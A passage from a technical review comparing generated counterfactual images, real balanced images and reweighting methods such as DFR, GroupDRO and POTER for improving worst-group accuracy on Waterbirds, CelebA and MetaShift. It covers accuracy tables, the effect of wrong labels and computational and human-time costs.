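| Waterbirds | 532 | 89.7% | 312 | 84.1% |
| | | | 468 | 88.6% |
| | | | 624 | 85.9% |
| CelebA | 728 | 62.8% | 376 | 80.2% |
| | | | 564 | 82.6% |
| | | | 752 | 79.5% |
| MetaShift | 68 | 69.5% | 44 | 62.6% |
| | | | 88 | 68.5% |
| | | | 132 | 73.4% |

On Waterbirds, the best generated set scores within about a point of the balanced real set. The large gap in favor of generated images on CelebA may overstate their advantage, because the real images' 62.8% comes from the simplified refit described earlier and is 25.5 points below DFR's published score. The balanced set includes all 182 blond men in the validation set but only a random 182 of its 8,535 non-blond women, so a single draw of these women can be unrepresentative.

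The same simplified refit still reached 82.6% with the generated images, so they were less sensitive to the simplification. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because their generated sets need no random draw and balance finer subgroups than men and women with each hair colour. Both reasons may be true, but a developer who already has the real images can run DFR properly and get 88.3%.

#### How many real images a generated set is worth

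None of these studies directly measures how many real minority images a generated set can replace. That would require training with different numbers of real minority images, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, and finding the number that gives the same accuracy as the generated set. The table above allows a rough estimate for MetaShift, where 88 generated images did almost as well as 68 real ones. But on Waterbirds, increasing the number of generated images from 468 to 624 lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, so no fixed ratio of generated to real images can hold.

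Another rough guide comes from comparing Diffusion Driven Balancing with DFR. On Waterbirds, the first added 769 repainted waterbirds on land after filtering, while the second used 133 real ones to refit the last layer. Their scores were almost the same. On CelebA, Yazdan Parast and colleagues varied the number of generated images:

| Generated non-blond women | 2,000 generated blond men | 3,000 | 4,000 |
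|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.7% |

Doubling the number of generated blond men made no clear difference, and none of these versions reached the 88.3% that DFR achieved with 182 real ones. DFR retrains only the last layer, while the other method retrains the whole network, so the images may not explain the entire gap. Still, the result suggests that a modest number of real exceptions can help as much as thousands of generated ones.

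The real images also need to be ones the network hasn't trained on. Jo and colleagues list a version of DFR that refits on balanced training photographs, which scores 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA, even though the CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men. The network has already learned to fit those photographs, so they presumably reveal less about its mistakes. Generated images also meet this condition when a developer uses them only for the refit, which may be why they work so well in SAGE.

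### Combining generated images with reweighting

Developers can combine these approaches. Qraitem and colleagues also used reweighting methods in the second stage of From Fake to Real, after pretraining on synthetic images. The pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by about 13 points with GroupDRO, 13 with resampling and 4 with DFR. These figures are averages over three datasets and five levels of bias, with 90% to 99.9% of each class following the usual pattern.

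DFR probably gained least because its refit already uses balanced real images. The average also includes training sets in which only one image in a thousand breaks the pattern, so reweighting had very few exceptions to upweight. The gain could be smaller on a dataset like Waterbirds, where 5% of images are exceptions.

Models pretrained on synthetic images and then trained normally on real ones averaged 70.3%, and using GroupDRO or resampling in the second stage added about 3 points. Based on these figures, GroupDRO and resampling without synthetic images must have averaged about 60%, so most of the improvement came from the pretraining.

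Reweighting also helped when real and synthetic images were mixed. Adding equal numbers of synthetic images to every group gave 52.6% with ordinary training and up to 69.0% with a method that balanced both background and image source. Even 69.0% was slightly below the result from pretraining without reweighting.

Other results give no sign that adding generated images improves on DFR alone. Luo and colleagues list ASPIRE combined with DFR at 85.3% on Waterbirds and 85.5% on CelebA, both below DFR's published scores without generated images. Basu and colleagues' two-stage method, which also ends with a refit on real images, scores below DFR alone too. The scores come from different papers, so they cannot prove that the generated images did harm.

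#### When the generated images have wrong labels

Combining generated counterfactuals with reweighting is especially risky if failed object edits add wrongly labelled images to a minority group. GroupDRO then gives that group more weight because its loss is high, and JTT and AFR give more weight to the individual mislabelled images for the same reason.

Jo and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly changing labels in the Waterbirds training set. With 30% of labels changed, GroupDRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% and AFR from 88.3% to 52.9%, while POTER fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. POTER compares each image with correctly labelled minority images and gives it little weight if it looks different from them, regardless of its loss.

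Jo and colleagues also changed labels only in the minority groups, which is closer to what failed object edits would do. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using similar images, fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds. POTER's weights might therefore work well for filtering generated images, and unlike the filter in Diffusion Driven Balancing, they do not depend on the biased classifier's predictions. However, Jo and colleagues tested only real images with changed labels. POTER also needs some real images from the minority groups, and Jo and colleagues describe validation sets that lack a group entirely as an open problem.

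### What each approach costs

Reweighting needs very little computation. POTER calculates its weights within seconds, even on the largest dataset Jo and colleagues tried, and then trains the network once. DFR's refit takes minutes. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that also takes a few minutes and needs no labels for the spurious feature. The method treats images whose features are closer to another class's average than to their own class's as the minority, then rescales the features so that the minority and majority of each class both move towards a balanced average. Li, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

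Generating counterfactual images takes more computation than reweighting. For Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and kept about 19,000 new pictures. Each took 20 denoising steps at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024, or about 380,000 steps of a large diffusion model in total. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 100 passes through each dataset on two high-end consumer graphics cards, then generated 162,770 pictures for CelebA alone. AutoBackSwap needs less computation because its inpainting network does not need repeated denoising steps and fills each background only once.

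Human time may matter more than computing time, and which method needs less of it depends on how rare the exceptions are. Marking the birds for AutoBackSwap took a little over four hours. The alternative is to search unsorted waterbird photographs for 133 that show a bird on land, as many as DFR uses. If one photograph in 20 qualifies, someone spending five seconds on each would look through 2,660 photographs in about 3.7 hours. If only one in 1,000 qualifies, the search would take about 185 hours and cover 133,000 photographs, while the time needed to mark birds for background swaps would stay the same.
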